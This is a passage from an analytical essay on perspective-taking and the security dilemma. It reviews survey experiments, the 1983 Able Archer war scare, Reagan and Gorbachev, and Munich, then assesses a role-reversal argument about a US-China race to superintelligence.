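Nationalism was a more consistent influence. More nationalistic people were more hawkish, especially if they thought the other side had hostile motives. In the preprint's simulation, a moderate rise in nationalism makes mutual escalation much more likely, but this result follows from the simulation's assumptions and doesn't show how China and the United States would behave.

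### Reminding people of the security dilemma

Perhaps people need an explanation of the problem more than an exercise in imagination. To find out, Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed the Chinese and American publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that, according to various theorists, should make the security dilemma less severe:

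- whether offensive and defensive weapons look different
- the economic dependence of the two countries on each other
- nuclear weapons
- the reciprocal nature of the dilemma.

None of the four easily changed respondents' perceptions of threat. Bell and Quek conclude that their findings fit the view that the security dilemma is relatively hard to resolve, at least between the United States and China.

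The result for the reciprocal reminder is the most discouraging for advocates of perspective-taking, because that reminder contains the main lesson of the spiral model. Someone can accept that defensive steps often look threatening and still conclude that the other side has misunderstood. An American who learns about the dilemma may think that China should stop worrying about American ships, and a Chinese citizen may think the same about America and Chinese ships.

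Bell and Quek's results are weaker evidence against changing the circumstances themselves, because a survey question about whether weapons look different does not change the weapons. The experiment therefore casts doubt on public education as an easy remedy, but not on arms control.

### Does it help people cooperate?

The results are somewhat better when people consider a treaty instead of a military confrontation. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, surveyed 6,292 people in three waves, asking Americans whether the United States should join a hypothetical agreement on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some respondents, chosen at random, first had to consider the agreement from the viewpoint of China's or India's leader.

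Perspective-taking modestly increased average support for the agreement, but the whole effect came from people with weak party attachments. According to The Journal of Politics, the largest changes were among independents and moderate Republicans. Casler and Groves had expected this pattern because people with strong party loyalties rarely change their minds, and Democrats already tend to support international cooperation.

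In the same surveys, people who described themselves as more empathetic were considerably more likely to support treaties. But asking people to take another leader's perspective had a much smaller effect than this correlation suggests. The more empathetic respondents may have differed from the others in many other ways, including their politics, so the correlation doesn't show that more empathy would bring more support.

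The exercise seems to have worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, not by improving their strategic reasoning. This is closer to what White called sympathy than to the realistic understanding he recommended. A method that works through warmth might not help much with a rival that people strongly dislike.

However, the effect did not depend on whether the other country was China or India, so naming a rival is not enough to make perspective-taking backfire. The kind of problem may matter more, because both sides can gain from a treaty, while a naval confrontation is about who will give way.

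### What happens in competitive games?

Laboratory experiments also show that the effect of perspective-taking depends on the situation. In a study that Abbe reviews, students in Zhejiang, China, decided how much money to send to a partner. Those who took the partner's perspective sent more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In competition, they trusted the partner less because they expected little goodwill.

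The psychologist Jason Pierce and his colleagues call perspective-taking a "relational amplifier". It helped cooperating people find common interests, but it made competitors focus on what the other person might do to them. Competitors who took each other's perspective became more willing to lie, apparently because they felt they needed to protect themselves from a selfish opponent.

Perspective-taking can also be useful without making anyone more generous. A meta-analysis of studies on negotiation and similar tasks found that perspective-taking generally benefited the person who did it, but that both sides gained only when they saw the task as a collaboration. In negotiations between East Asian and North American participants, those who considered the other person's culture obtained more for themselves but did not increase the total to be shared. A state that understands its rival well may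 use that knowledge to reassure or exploit it, so the rival has some reason to worry about being understood that well.

A study of a simulated arms race is more encouraging. Canadian participants negotiated face to face over several rounds, each trying to do as well as possible against an "enemy". When both people in a pair took the other's perspective, they tended to earn more together and reach more peaceful outcomes. Pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other person, had fewer peaceful outcomes. This supports White's distinction between understanding opponents and feeling for them, but it does not fit easily with Casler and Groves's finding that warmth increased support for treaties. The results are also correlational, so other traits that people good at perspective-taking may have, such as patience or skill, could explain the peaceful outcomes.

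### Trying to understand is not the same as understanding

Most of these experiments didn't measure whether participants had understood the other side correctly. Landau-Wells surveyed 839 Americans to measure this. All first rated how dangerous they considered either climate change or illegal immigration, from 0 to 100. Half then rated how relevant nine possible concerns were to them, such as bodily harm, financial loss and a decline in their group's status. They also rated how strongly they felt ten emotions about the issue. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer the same questions.

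Worried people worry about different things, so Landau-Wells compared the guesses with a range of answers rather than a single correct one. She treated each person's ratings as a point in space and found the region that the worried people's answers occupied, a method ecologists use to describe the conditions in which a species lives. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that region, and compared the results with 500 simulated sets of random answers.

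On average, the guesses were better than chance, but this was entirely due to participants who considered the issue at least moderately dangerous. The other participants' guesses were no better than chance, and in many cases were worse.

In many cases, the guesses of people who saw little danger missed the region more often than random answers did, but their misses were closer to it. Similarly, a darts player who aims carefully at a spot just beside the board will miss with nearly every dart, though not by much. A player who throws in random directions will miss by more on average but will sometimes hit the board. Landau-Wells infers that the people guessing were making an effort but had the wrong picture of the people who were worried.

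Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous multiplied the odds of an accurate guess by two to three. For example, if someone without that belief had a 50 per cent chance of being right, someone with it would have a 67 to 75 per cent chance. Political party and ideology did not explain the difference. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first, as some advocates of empathy recommend, did not significantly help.

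This is a particular problem in a security dilemma, where officials who see no danger in their own AI programme have to work out why a rival fears it, much as the least accurate participants had to explain a fear they did not share. The same finding suggests that American and Chinese officials who both fear losing control of AI might understand that fear in each other better than each other's fears of domination or containment.

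But Landau-Wells's participants were guessing what worried their fellow Americans about familiar domestic political issues, not judging a foreign rival, and nobody was trying to deceive them. She expects that hostility could make the task harder. Guessing one leader's views would also be harder, because far fewer answers would be correct than for a varied group. But an intelligence analyst may have studied that leader for years, while the participants had only their general knowledge.

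Professional knowledge does not guarantee accuracy either. Kertzer and co-authors compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes. They misjudged their own country, where polls are plentiful and people can say what they think.

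### Asking instead of imagining

The psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley argued in 2018 that understanding another person's mind requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective", meaning asking what the person thinks rather than trying to imagine it. This fits Landau-Wells's results, because someone with mistaken beliefs about another person can't correct them by reasoning more carefully from those same beliefs.

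Abbe reaches a similar conclusion about national security. She recommends "perspective seeking", in which officials look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong and change their beliefs accordingly. Competition can discourage this search. American negotiators often assume that the other side's interests are opposed to theirs on nearly every issue. In studies that Abbe cites, this assumption led them to seek less information about those interests, judge them less accurately, and overestimate how well they understood the issues.

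Asking is also harder between China and the United States than between two people in a laboratory. Few people in either country speak the other's language, and travel between the two has declined since the pandemic. Governments may also lie about their intentions, as the models of cheap talk show.

Still, a rival's answer can be informative even if its promises are not. Suppose American officials believe China's main worry about the US AI programme is military, but Chinese officials keep asking about access to chips. The Americans learn that their picture of China's worries may be incomplete, although they still don't know whether China would behave peacefully with more chips.

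### Do national thinking styles matter?

Abbe wrote her monograph for the US Army War College, which published it in August 2026. Much of it concerns differences between Western and East Asian ways of thinking. She argues that East Asian observers pay more attention to context and consider more explanations for someone's behaviour, while Western observers more often explain behaviour by a person's character and assume that others see what they see. She concludes that this may give Chinese observers a slight advantage in understanding Americans.

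In one experiment, two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of objects, and one of them, the director, tells the other which objects to move. The director cannot see some of the objects, so the other person has to ignore those when following instructions. In a comparison that Abbe cites, 65 per cent of American participants moved the wrong object or had to ask what the director meant. Only one Chinese participant did so, on a single trial.

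Other studies do not show such a clear difference. A similar experiment found comparable biases in British and Taiwanese participants. In another study, Singaporean participants adopted a stranger's viewpoint more readily than Americans did when writing a story about him, but the Americans were less likely to endorse stereotypes afterwards.

Even if the difference in the grid experiment is real, knowing which objects a director can see is much easier than knowing why a government is afraid. Many of the studies also compare Americans with Japanese, Korean or Singaporean participants, so their results may not apply to officials in Beijing. Abbe acknowledges that individuals and groups within a culture vary widely.

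The experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek gives a further reason to doubt that taking a rival's perspective reduces fear. Chinese respondents took a harsher view of American intentions and became more inclined to escalate. We would expect them to have become more conciliatory if Chinese people were better at taking another's perspective and if this reduced fear. Abbe, discussing this result, sees adversarial perceptions as the main distortion on the Chinese side. Any general skill at seeing other viewpoints was therefore not enough to overcome distrust of a particular rival.

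Officials who learn about national thinking styles may also turn them into stereotypes. Abbe describes a study in which British and American students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, when the two groups' values were quite similar. In a related test, American adults judged Chinese values more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student. Some projection can therefore correct an exaggerated belief in difference, but it will mislead people where the difference is real.

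Her practical advice does not depend much on the claims about culture. In one technique, which the US Army taught at Fort Leavenworth until 2020, officers consider separately how their own side sees itself, how it sees the rival, how the rival sees it and how the rival sees itself. Applied to AI, an American official might write that the United States sees its chip controls as protection and that China sees them as containment, then look for evidence for each statement. This is more demanding than asking "How would I feel in their place?", because the official has to research how the rival sees itself.

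### Would leaders and groups respond in the same way?

The main experiments on China and the United States used members of the public rather than leaders. Leaders might respond differently because they have more information and experience. Kertzer tested this assumption more generally by comparing 162 pairs of experimental results, with one result in each pair from political elites and the other from the public. He found that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. When their political attitudes differ, it is often because elites are a different mix of people, not because they have more expertise.

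This makes it harder to dismiss the surveys because they sampled ordinary people. It doesn't show that perspective-taking in particular would affect a president or a general secretary the way it affects a survey respondent. A leader may also have met the rival's leader several times, which a survey can't reproduce.

Leaders usually decide in groups, and groups do not reliably correct individual mistakes. Kertzer and three co-authors ran three large experiments on biases that can make people more hawkish, such as seeing an accident as deliberate. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. More diverse groups were no less biased and slightly more likely to disagree.

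In a later experiment, groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their judgement less when they received new information. If that pattern holds in governments, a committee that starts with a wrong view of its rival may hold it longer than a single official would, so it would help to seek the rival's perspective before the committee's first discussion.

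The choice of advisers also matters. A study of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that aggressive choices became more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after accounting for the president's own views. An adviser whose job is to present the rival's perspective could therefore make a difference, but might be outnumbered.

Time pressure is another obstacle. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey, an analysis of Cold War documents and a case study of President Reagan. They found that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Perspective-taking of the kind White recommended requires careful thought, and leaders may have the least time for it in a crisis. Pomeroy's finding that a sense of power encourages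 intuitive thinking suggests that leaders of strong states may also be less inclined to consider a rival's perspective.

Public reactions can matter even if leaders think differently from their citizens, because a leader who makes a concession may have to defend it at home. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, summarized on a University of Hong Kong page, Alastair Iain Johnston and Kai Quek tested several justifications a leader could give for backing down in a crisis. Approval was higher when the leader cited China's peaceful identity or the costs to its development than when the leader gave no justification. Approval fell when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. A Chinese leader who understood American fears might therefore still find it hard to act on that understanding under pressure.

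### Testing role reversal on AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. Participants considered warships, treaties, money, climate change and immigration, and the results varied with the subject and with how people saw the other side. AI could resemble a naval confrontation if people think about who will dominate, or a climate treaty if they think about a danger both countries share. The experiments suggest that perspective-taking would be more likely to help when people think about the shared danger, but an AI race combines that danger with a contest for dominance.

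Researchers could test directly whether perspective-taking reduces fear by asking Americans to imagine that China had a clear lead in AI, and then to guess what Chinese respondents fear from American AI. Chinese respondents would do the reverse. Researchers could compare the guesses with the other country's actual answers to measure accuracy, and also measure changes in fear and support for racing. They could tell some participants about the risk of domination and others about the risk of losing control. If both publics became more accurate but no less afraid, their remaining fear would come from what they had correctly understood about each other.

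## What happened when leaders tried to see through an adversary's eyes?

In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev each came to believe that his own country frightened the other, and the rivalry eased. In 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain tried to understand Hitler's grievances and misjudged him. These cases are harder to interpret than experiments because much else was changing at the same time, but they involve leaders who commanded real armies.

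### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983, NATO held its yearly Able Archer exercise to rehearse how it would order the use of nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. Reagan had called it an "evil empire" in March, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

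Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. The National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*, a chapter of the US government's official documentary history, reproduces an account by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. He learned that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert on 2 November, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A report that arrived in December described preparations in another Soviet air army for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

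Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response, and the Soviet aircraft soon returned to normal. He gave this advice because he thought there was too little evidence to justify an alert, not because he understood Soviet fear. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known more. Better information might have made the situation more dangerous, because forces bracing for a surprise attack look much like forces preparing to launch one.

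### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House independently of the agencies, disagreed. It thought the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarizes the board's long-secret review, which drew on hundreds of documents and over 75 interviews with American and British officials.

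The board noted that parts of the 1983 manoeuvres could have looked like preparations for a real attack. The US Air Force had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence, and some aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter and suspended almost all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The board accused American analysts of a grave error. They knew the United States would not start a war and assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too. Jervis described the same failure of empathy in his account of spirals.

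The historian Simon Miles replies in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that American beliefs about Soviet fear do not prove that Soviet leaders were afraid. He used memoirs, interviews and archives from the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect how NATO really saw the situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting about the airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic matters.

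Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise's script moved on to nuclear weapons. If the exercise had been a cover for an attack, that was when the Soviets would have had most reason to stay alert. The board, however, dates the end of the flight suspension a day later. In September, a Soviet warning system had falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which would be surprising if it had seriously expected an attack.

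According to Miles, most accounts of a near-war go back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky described urgent telegrams from Moscow about preparations for a first strike, but nobody has found them in the archives. But the evidence for the air force alert comes from other sources, since Gordievsky knew nothing about it. Miles's own evidence is also incomplete, because the KGB's archives remain closed and retired Soviet officials may not want to admit they were frightened.

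Soviet leaders may have feared a gradual shift in military power rather than a surprise attack. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that they were not very nervous about an immediate confrontation but were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had said two years earlier that the Americans wanted superiority so that they could declare checkmate without a war. This fear resembles the commitment problem more than Schelling's fear of surprise attack, and it fits most of the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Some Soviet air units took precautions, but the country's leaders probably did not think an attack was imminent.

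### What Reagan concluded

In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them, "without being in any way soft on them". He added that he couldn't think of anything they had that anyone would want. He recognized their fear but, in this entry at least, did not connect it with anything the United States had done.

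In his memoir, Reagan wrote that after three years in office he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans". Leffler (2018) presents this line as a diary entry, but it comes from the memoir, which appeared in 1990, when Reagan knew how events had turned out.

Reagan's public language changed within two months of the diary entry. In his *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations* of 16 January 1984, he spoke of opportunities for peace and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, getting on well with an American one. But he still placed the responsibility on Moscow, saying in the closing passage (transcribed by the film library Footage Farm) that there would be peace if the Soviet government wanted it.

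Able Archer probably had little to do with the speech. The president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention the exercise while it was going on. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech traces it to a meeting of senior officials on 19 November, the day after Reagan's diary entry. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, had already proposed a similar policy in March. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's National Security Advisor, said in 1988 that the president had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. He also said that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that the war scare did not change his policy.

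Other evidence suggests that Reagan took the fear more seriously than McFarlane remembered. In June 1984 CIA director William Casey sent him a memorandum about the Soviet military measures. Casey thought their high cost made Soviet expressions of concern more believable, the National Security Archive reports, so he was in effect treating the measures as a costly signal of fear. Reagan called the events "really scary". According to another National Security Archive posting, he also asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders were really afraid, and wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet them and find out, which Abbe would call perspective seeking.

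Reagan had other reasons to negotiate. He hated nuclear weapons, and on the day of the diary entry he also had a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war. Some of the officials most hostile to the Soviet Union had left the White House. Public opposition to nuclear weapons had influenced his proposals since 1981, when he offered to cancel the new missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes Reagan as saying that this offer "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

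Empathy therefore better explains how Reagan negotiated than why he did. Leffler, who considers empathy more important than the American arms build-up, cites the records of Reagan's meetings with his advisers. In December 1984 Reagan said he was willing to admit that the Soviet Union was suspicious of the United States. The following March, Vice President Bush went to Moscow with talking points that included the admission missing from the diary entry, that some American words and actions "sound threatening and hostile to you". In 1986 Reagan told his advisers to look for an agreement that would not make Gorbachev look as if he had given up everything.

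Reagan understood Soviet fears but would not give up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defence. He told his advisers that the United States did not want the ability to strike first, but that the Soviets probably wouldn't believe it. His solution was to offer them the technology. When he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, the talks failed because Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand to confine SDI testing to the laboratory.

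### Gorbachev's cuts

Reagan's change of tone achieved little until Gorbachev took office in March 1985. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe in November 1983, and Andropov and his successor both died within months of answering Reagan's letters and speeches. Gorbachev told a party congress in 1986 that security could only be mutual. An earlier Soviet decision to deploy SS-20 missiles against Western Europe had led NATO to plan its own deployment, and Gorbachev later called the Soviet decision an unforgivable adventure. He was criticizing his own side for alarming the other, which Reagan had not done in his diary.

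Mikhail Gorbachev accepted larger cuts than he asked of the other side. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people and its forces in Europe by 10,000 tanks, without waiting for NATO to do the same. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

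The Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a strong reason to save money. Leffler writes that he wanted to cut military spending and improve living standards, and that both ideals and economic realities drove his concessions. Anatoly Chernyaev, his closest aide, said that American arms and rhetoric had perhaps played no role. Chernyaev may have been protecting Gorbachev's reputation, since few politicians like to say that a rival forced them to make concessions.

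Gorbachev's choice of cuts helps to separate the two motives. A government that only needed money could have brought home whichever units cost the most. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units, which would have saved little money but were among the forces NATO would have feared most in a surprise attack. So although he wanted cuts to save money, an understanding of Western fears helps to explain which units he chose. Earlier leaders had also faced years of economic stagnation without making such offers, although by 1988 the economy's problems were worse and harder to deny.

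Gorbachev first had to become less afraid himself. In Leffler's view, Reagan's sincerity helped convince Gorbachev that the danger to the Soviet Union came from stronger economies rather than an attack. The introduction to Reagan's *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (1985) notes that the two leaders agreed at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, that neither country would seek military superiority. Gorbachev said in 1999 that he had never been afraid of SDI, because his experts thought it would not work. That is hard to reconcile with his refusal at Reykjavik, and he may have become less worried over time.

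Many American officials did not believe Gorbachev had changed. In August 1987, State Department analysts thought he wanted to rebuild the economy to extend Soviet power worldwide. Agreements still followed, including a 1990 treaty that set equal limits on the two alliances' tanks in Europe. Whether the policy turned out well depends on whose interests count. It made a war in Europe much less likely, but Gorbachev's reforms at home helped break up the state he was trying to save.

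### Munich

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. Chamberlain flew to Germany three times. As Jervis noted, British leaders were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and this demand seemed to fit that view. The peace settlement of 1919 had promised self-determination to other nations, and many people in Britain thought it had treated Germany harshly. After their first meeting, Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". At Munich, Britain and France agreed to give him the territory.

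Hitler had told his military commanders in November 1937 that he intended to take Austria and Czechoslovakia and win more land for Germany. In March 1939 he occupied Prague. Chamberlain had understood a grievance that many Germans felt, but had mistaken it for Hitler's aim. By imagining himself in Germany's position, he could work out what a reasonable statesman would want, but not what Hitler wanted.

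Up to the Munich agreement, Hitler's demands had not clearly shown whether he had limited grievances or wanted to conquer Europe, because either kind of leader would have asked for the Sudetenland. His seizure of Prague was different, because most of the people there were Czech. To illustrate with invented numbers, a British official might have thought the two explanations equally likely before the seizure. If a leader with limited grievances had a 5 per cent chance of seizing Prague and a conqueror had an 80 per cent chance, the seizure would have lowered the official's belief in limited grievances from 50 to 6 per cent. The British government changed course and promised within weeks to defend Poland. By then, Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications and Germany had captured its weapons.

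Munich was only partly a failure of perspective-taking. Chamberlain's military advisers had told him that Britain could not save Czechoslovakia and needed time to rearm, and he dreaded another war like the last one. But he also believed the agreement might bring lasting peace, which suggests he wasn't only buying time. Historians still disagree about whether the delay helped Britain more than Germany.

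The psychiatrist Jerome Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, argued that rivals who see each other as warlike and treacherous tend to become so. He accepted that the Nazis really had been warlike and treacherous. The American analysts of 1984 may have mistaken real Soviet fear for propaganda, while Chamberlain mistook Hitler's ambition for grievance. A rule of always believing what a rival says about its fears, or of never believing it, would have failed in one of these cases.

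### Information, freedom and the rival's answer

Reagan could compare intelligence reports with Matlock's lessons in Soviet history and culture, conversations with foreign ambassadors, and talks with the writer Suzanne Massie. Massie, in *Reagan’s Evolving Views on Russia and Their Relevance Today*, criticizes Americans for treating "Soviet" and "Russian" as the same thing, when Russians called their government "them". Gorbachev knew the strength of Soviet forces in Europe and could learn from Western leaders what the West feared. Chamberlain received warnings from the senior diplomat Robert Vansittart and others, but gave great weight to Hitler's personal assurances, which Hitler could give whether or not he meant them.

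All three leaders had some freedom to act on what they believed. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist protected him from accusations of weakness, and Gorbachev thought that any agreement Reagan signed would last. Gorbachev had the authority of a Soviet general secretary. In 1987 he strengthened his control of the armed forces by dismissing his defence minister after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square. Chamberlain had a large majority in Parliament but weak military options. A leader who is poorly placed for a confrontation has a motive to believe that the rival is harmless. Chamberlain and Gorbachev both had that motive, but only Gorbachev turned out to be right about his rival.

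The rival's response determined how each attempt ended, but some leaders risked more than others. Reagan lost almost nothing when Moscow did not respond to his early speeches and letters. Gorbachev's unilateral steps were safer than they looked because he gave up tanks but kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Chamberlain gave away another country's defences and could not get them back.

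These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often empathy succeeds. Reagan's and Gorbachev's are also part of the same reconciliation and do not count as separate successes. Leaders may often have understood a rival's fear and carried on as before, or held back in ways that left little trace in the archives. No one can know how the 1980s would have gone if Reagan had ignored Soviet fear, or if the Soviet economy had been healthy. These leaders were also arguing over territory and weapons that both sides could count, and governments cannot yet count AI in the same way.

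## Is the argument from reversed roles in an AI race sound?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum presents American readers with a scenario in which China is ahead in AI. China's public models are about six months better than American ones, and the few remaining informants in its secretive AI industry report that far stronger models are nearly finished. Beijing refuses to discuss limits. Members of Congress realize that the United States might win a war today but would have no chance against a China with superintelligence. Catching up would hardly help, because a lead of even a few months could be decisive. Congress decides to demand that China stop, and to launch a nuclear strike if China does not comply quickly.

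The essay then reverses the roles. The United States is actually ahead, and its president says it will win. If Americans would find a Chinese lead intolerable, they should expect Chinese leaders to feel the same about an American one. The essay sets aside the danger of losing control of AI and argues that the race would end in disaster even if American superintelligence were safe and in the right hands.

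### The premises

As a series of premises, the argument is:

1. If China were about to build superintelligence and refused to discuss limits, American leaders would believe that their country's independence was at risk.
2. Chinese promises of good behaviour would not change their minds, because nobody could enforce those promises afterwards.
3. American leaders would therefore take countermeasures, which might range from speeding up their own programme to sabotage or war.
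4. An American project without agreed limits would put Chinese leaders in a similar position.
5. Chinese leaders would judge that position, and respond to it, much as American leaders would.

It follows that if the United States comes close to superintelligence and refuses to discuss limits, Chinese leaders will feel threatened and take countermeasures.

The essay imagines the most extreme countermeasure, and there is reason to doubt that the United States would resort to it. In the early 1960s it considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. The argument would be stronger if it claimed only that an American government would spy on a Chinese project, sabotage it or try to overtake it, which is much easier to believe.

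The essay compares superintelligence with missile defence to show that the two positions are similar. The Soviet Union could safely fall behind in the Cold War because it could always retaliate. If the United States had started to build a device that could stop every Soviet missile, Moscow would have had to act or rely on American goodwill. Delaney also notes that the logic of sabotage still holds if China and the United States change places, or if Russia takes China's place. Russia may even have more reason to attack, because it can't compete in AI.

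People who argue for racing often rely on the fourth premise themselves. As Katzke and Futerman point out, the case for racing assumes that states understand how decisive superintelligence would be, and China is one of those states. Someone who says an American lead would be decisive cannot also say that China has nothing to fear from it.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that Chinese leaders want and believe roughly what American leaders would in their place.

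### A prediction, a moral claim and a policy

People use this argument to support three different conclusions, two of which need further premises.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the five premises |
|---|---|
| Prediction: China will fear an American lead and act on that fear | Nothing |
| Moral claim: China's fear is as justified as America's would be | The United States would treat a defeated rival no better than China would |
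| Policy claim: the United States should slow down or reassure China | This would reduce the overall danger more than racing would, even if China tried to exploit it |

A court case shows why these are separate. A guilty defendant may dread prison as much as an innocent one, and a judge can predict that either might flee without thinking their grievances are equal. The judge also can't decide what to do from the prediction alone, because generous bail might make the defendant less desperate, but a locked cell would also prevent an escape.

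Delaney likewise separates his forecast that China might sabotage American AI from the question of whether such a standoff would be good. Someone who wants the threat of sabotage to restrain both countries could make China more aware of the risks of superintelligence, while someone who wants the United States to race could use the same forecast to argue for protecting data centres and promising severe retaliation. For Delaney, the choice depends on three questions that people who agree about China's fears can still answer differently: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be.

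The policy claim does not depend on the moral claim either. An American who considers China's fear undeserved may still want to slow down, because an undeserved fear can cause a war.

The forum essay moves too quickly from prediction to policy. It proposes a worldwide moratorium, with the United States making the first commitments, and says that China would "certainly" join. That would be likely if fear of America were China's main reason for developing advanced AI, but China also wants economic growth. The essay also accepts that enforcing the moratorium would probably require nuclear threats, so part of the original danger would remain. *Against racing to AGI* makes a fuller case for restraint, arguing that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, and that cooperation is a viable alternative.

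### Would Americans be right to be more afraid?

Some supporters of racing think the thought experiment leaves out the most important fact: what kind of government wins. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, describes a Chinese government that watches its citizens, suppresses dissent and requires advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". American presidents, by contrast, have to deal with courts, a free press and elections. The United States was also the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union.

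If all of this is right, it seriously weakens the moral claim. It barely affects the prediction, because Chinese leaders will consider what they themselves would lose. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 in favour of using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Communist Party official could understand that sentence correctly and feel threatened by it. Amodei does not speak for the American government, but Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests.

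A fear can be justified in the sense that the feared event is likely, or in the sense that the event would be wrong. Chinese leaders may be accurate in fearing that American superintelligence would end their rule, even if a critic of that rule would welcome the result. Ordinary Chinese citizens could have a fair complaint whatever they think of the Party, because they might suffer in a war or live under foreign domination.

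Chinese leaders' fear may also be exaggerated. Delaney points out that a United States able to overthrow the Chinese government might still decide against it because of the lost trade or, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, the danger to American cities. But Chinese leaders could hardly rely on that decision, for the same reason that American leaders could not rely on a Chinese promise.

The moral difference between the two countries also depends on whether elected institutions would keep control of superintelligence. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that the technology could concentrate power in the government and the companies that built it, and so erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Drexel supports competition with China, but writes that American companies helped build China's surveillance system and that American AI may be weakening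 democracy at home. The relevant comparison is therefore between what each government would do if nobody could stop it. Their present conduct is evidence of this, but the American government's conduct mostly shows how it behaves under restraint.

### What if the rival is greedy?

The argument assumes that Chinese leaders have the same motive as the Americans in the thought experiment, who want to survive. But a China that wanted to expand would also object to American superintelligence, because it would block that expansion. Such a China would race even if it were certain that the United States was harmless, and it would describe its ambition as self-defence. The deterrence model describes rivals of this kind, and if it fits China, American restraint would give China time to catch up.

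Glaser adds that many states are both greedy and insecure. The table shows how he thinks each kind of state would tend to behave and how others should deal with it.

| The rival is | When it feels threatened | When it feels safe | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Arms, and may seize territory as a buffer | Holds back | Defensive forces, restraint and arms control |
| Greedy | Expands if it sees a chance | Expands if it sees a chance | Deterrence |
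| Mixed | Expands out of both fear and ambition | Still wants to expand | Strong deterrence that adds as little as possible to its fear |

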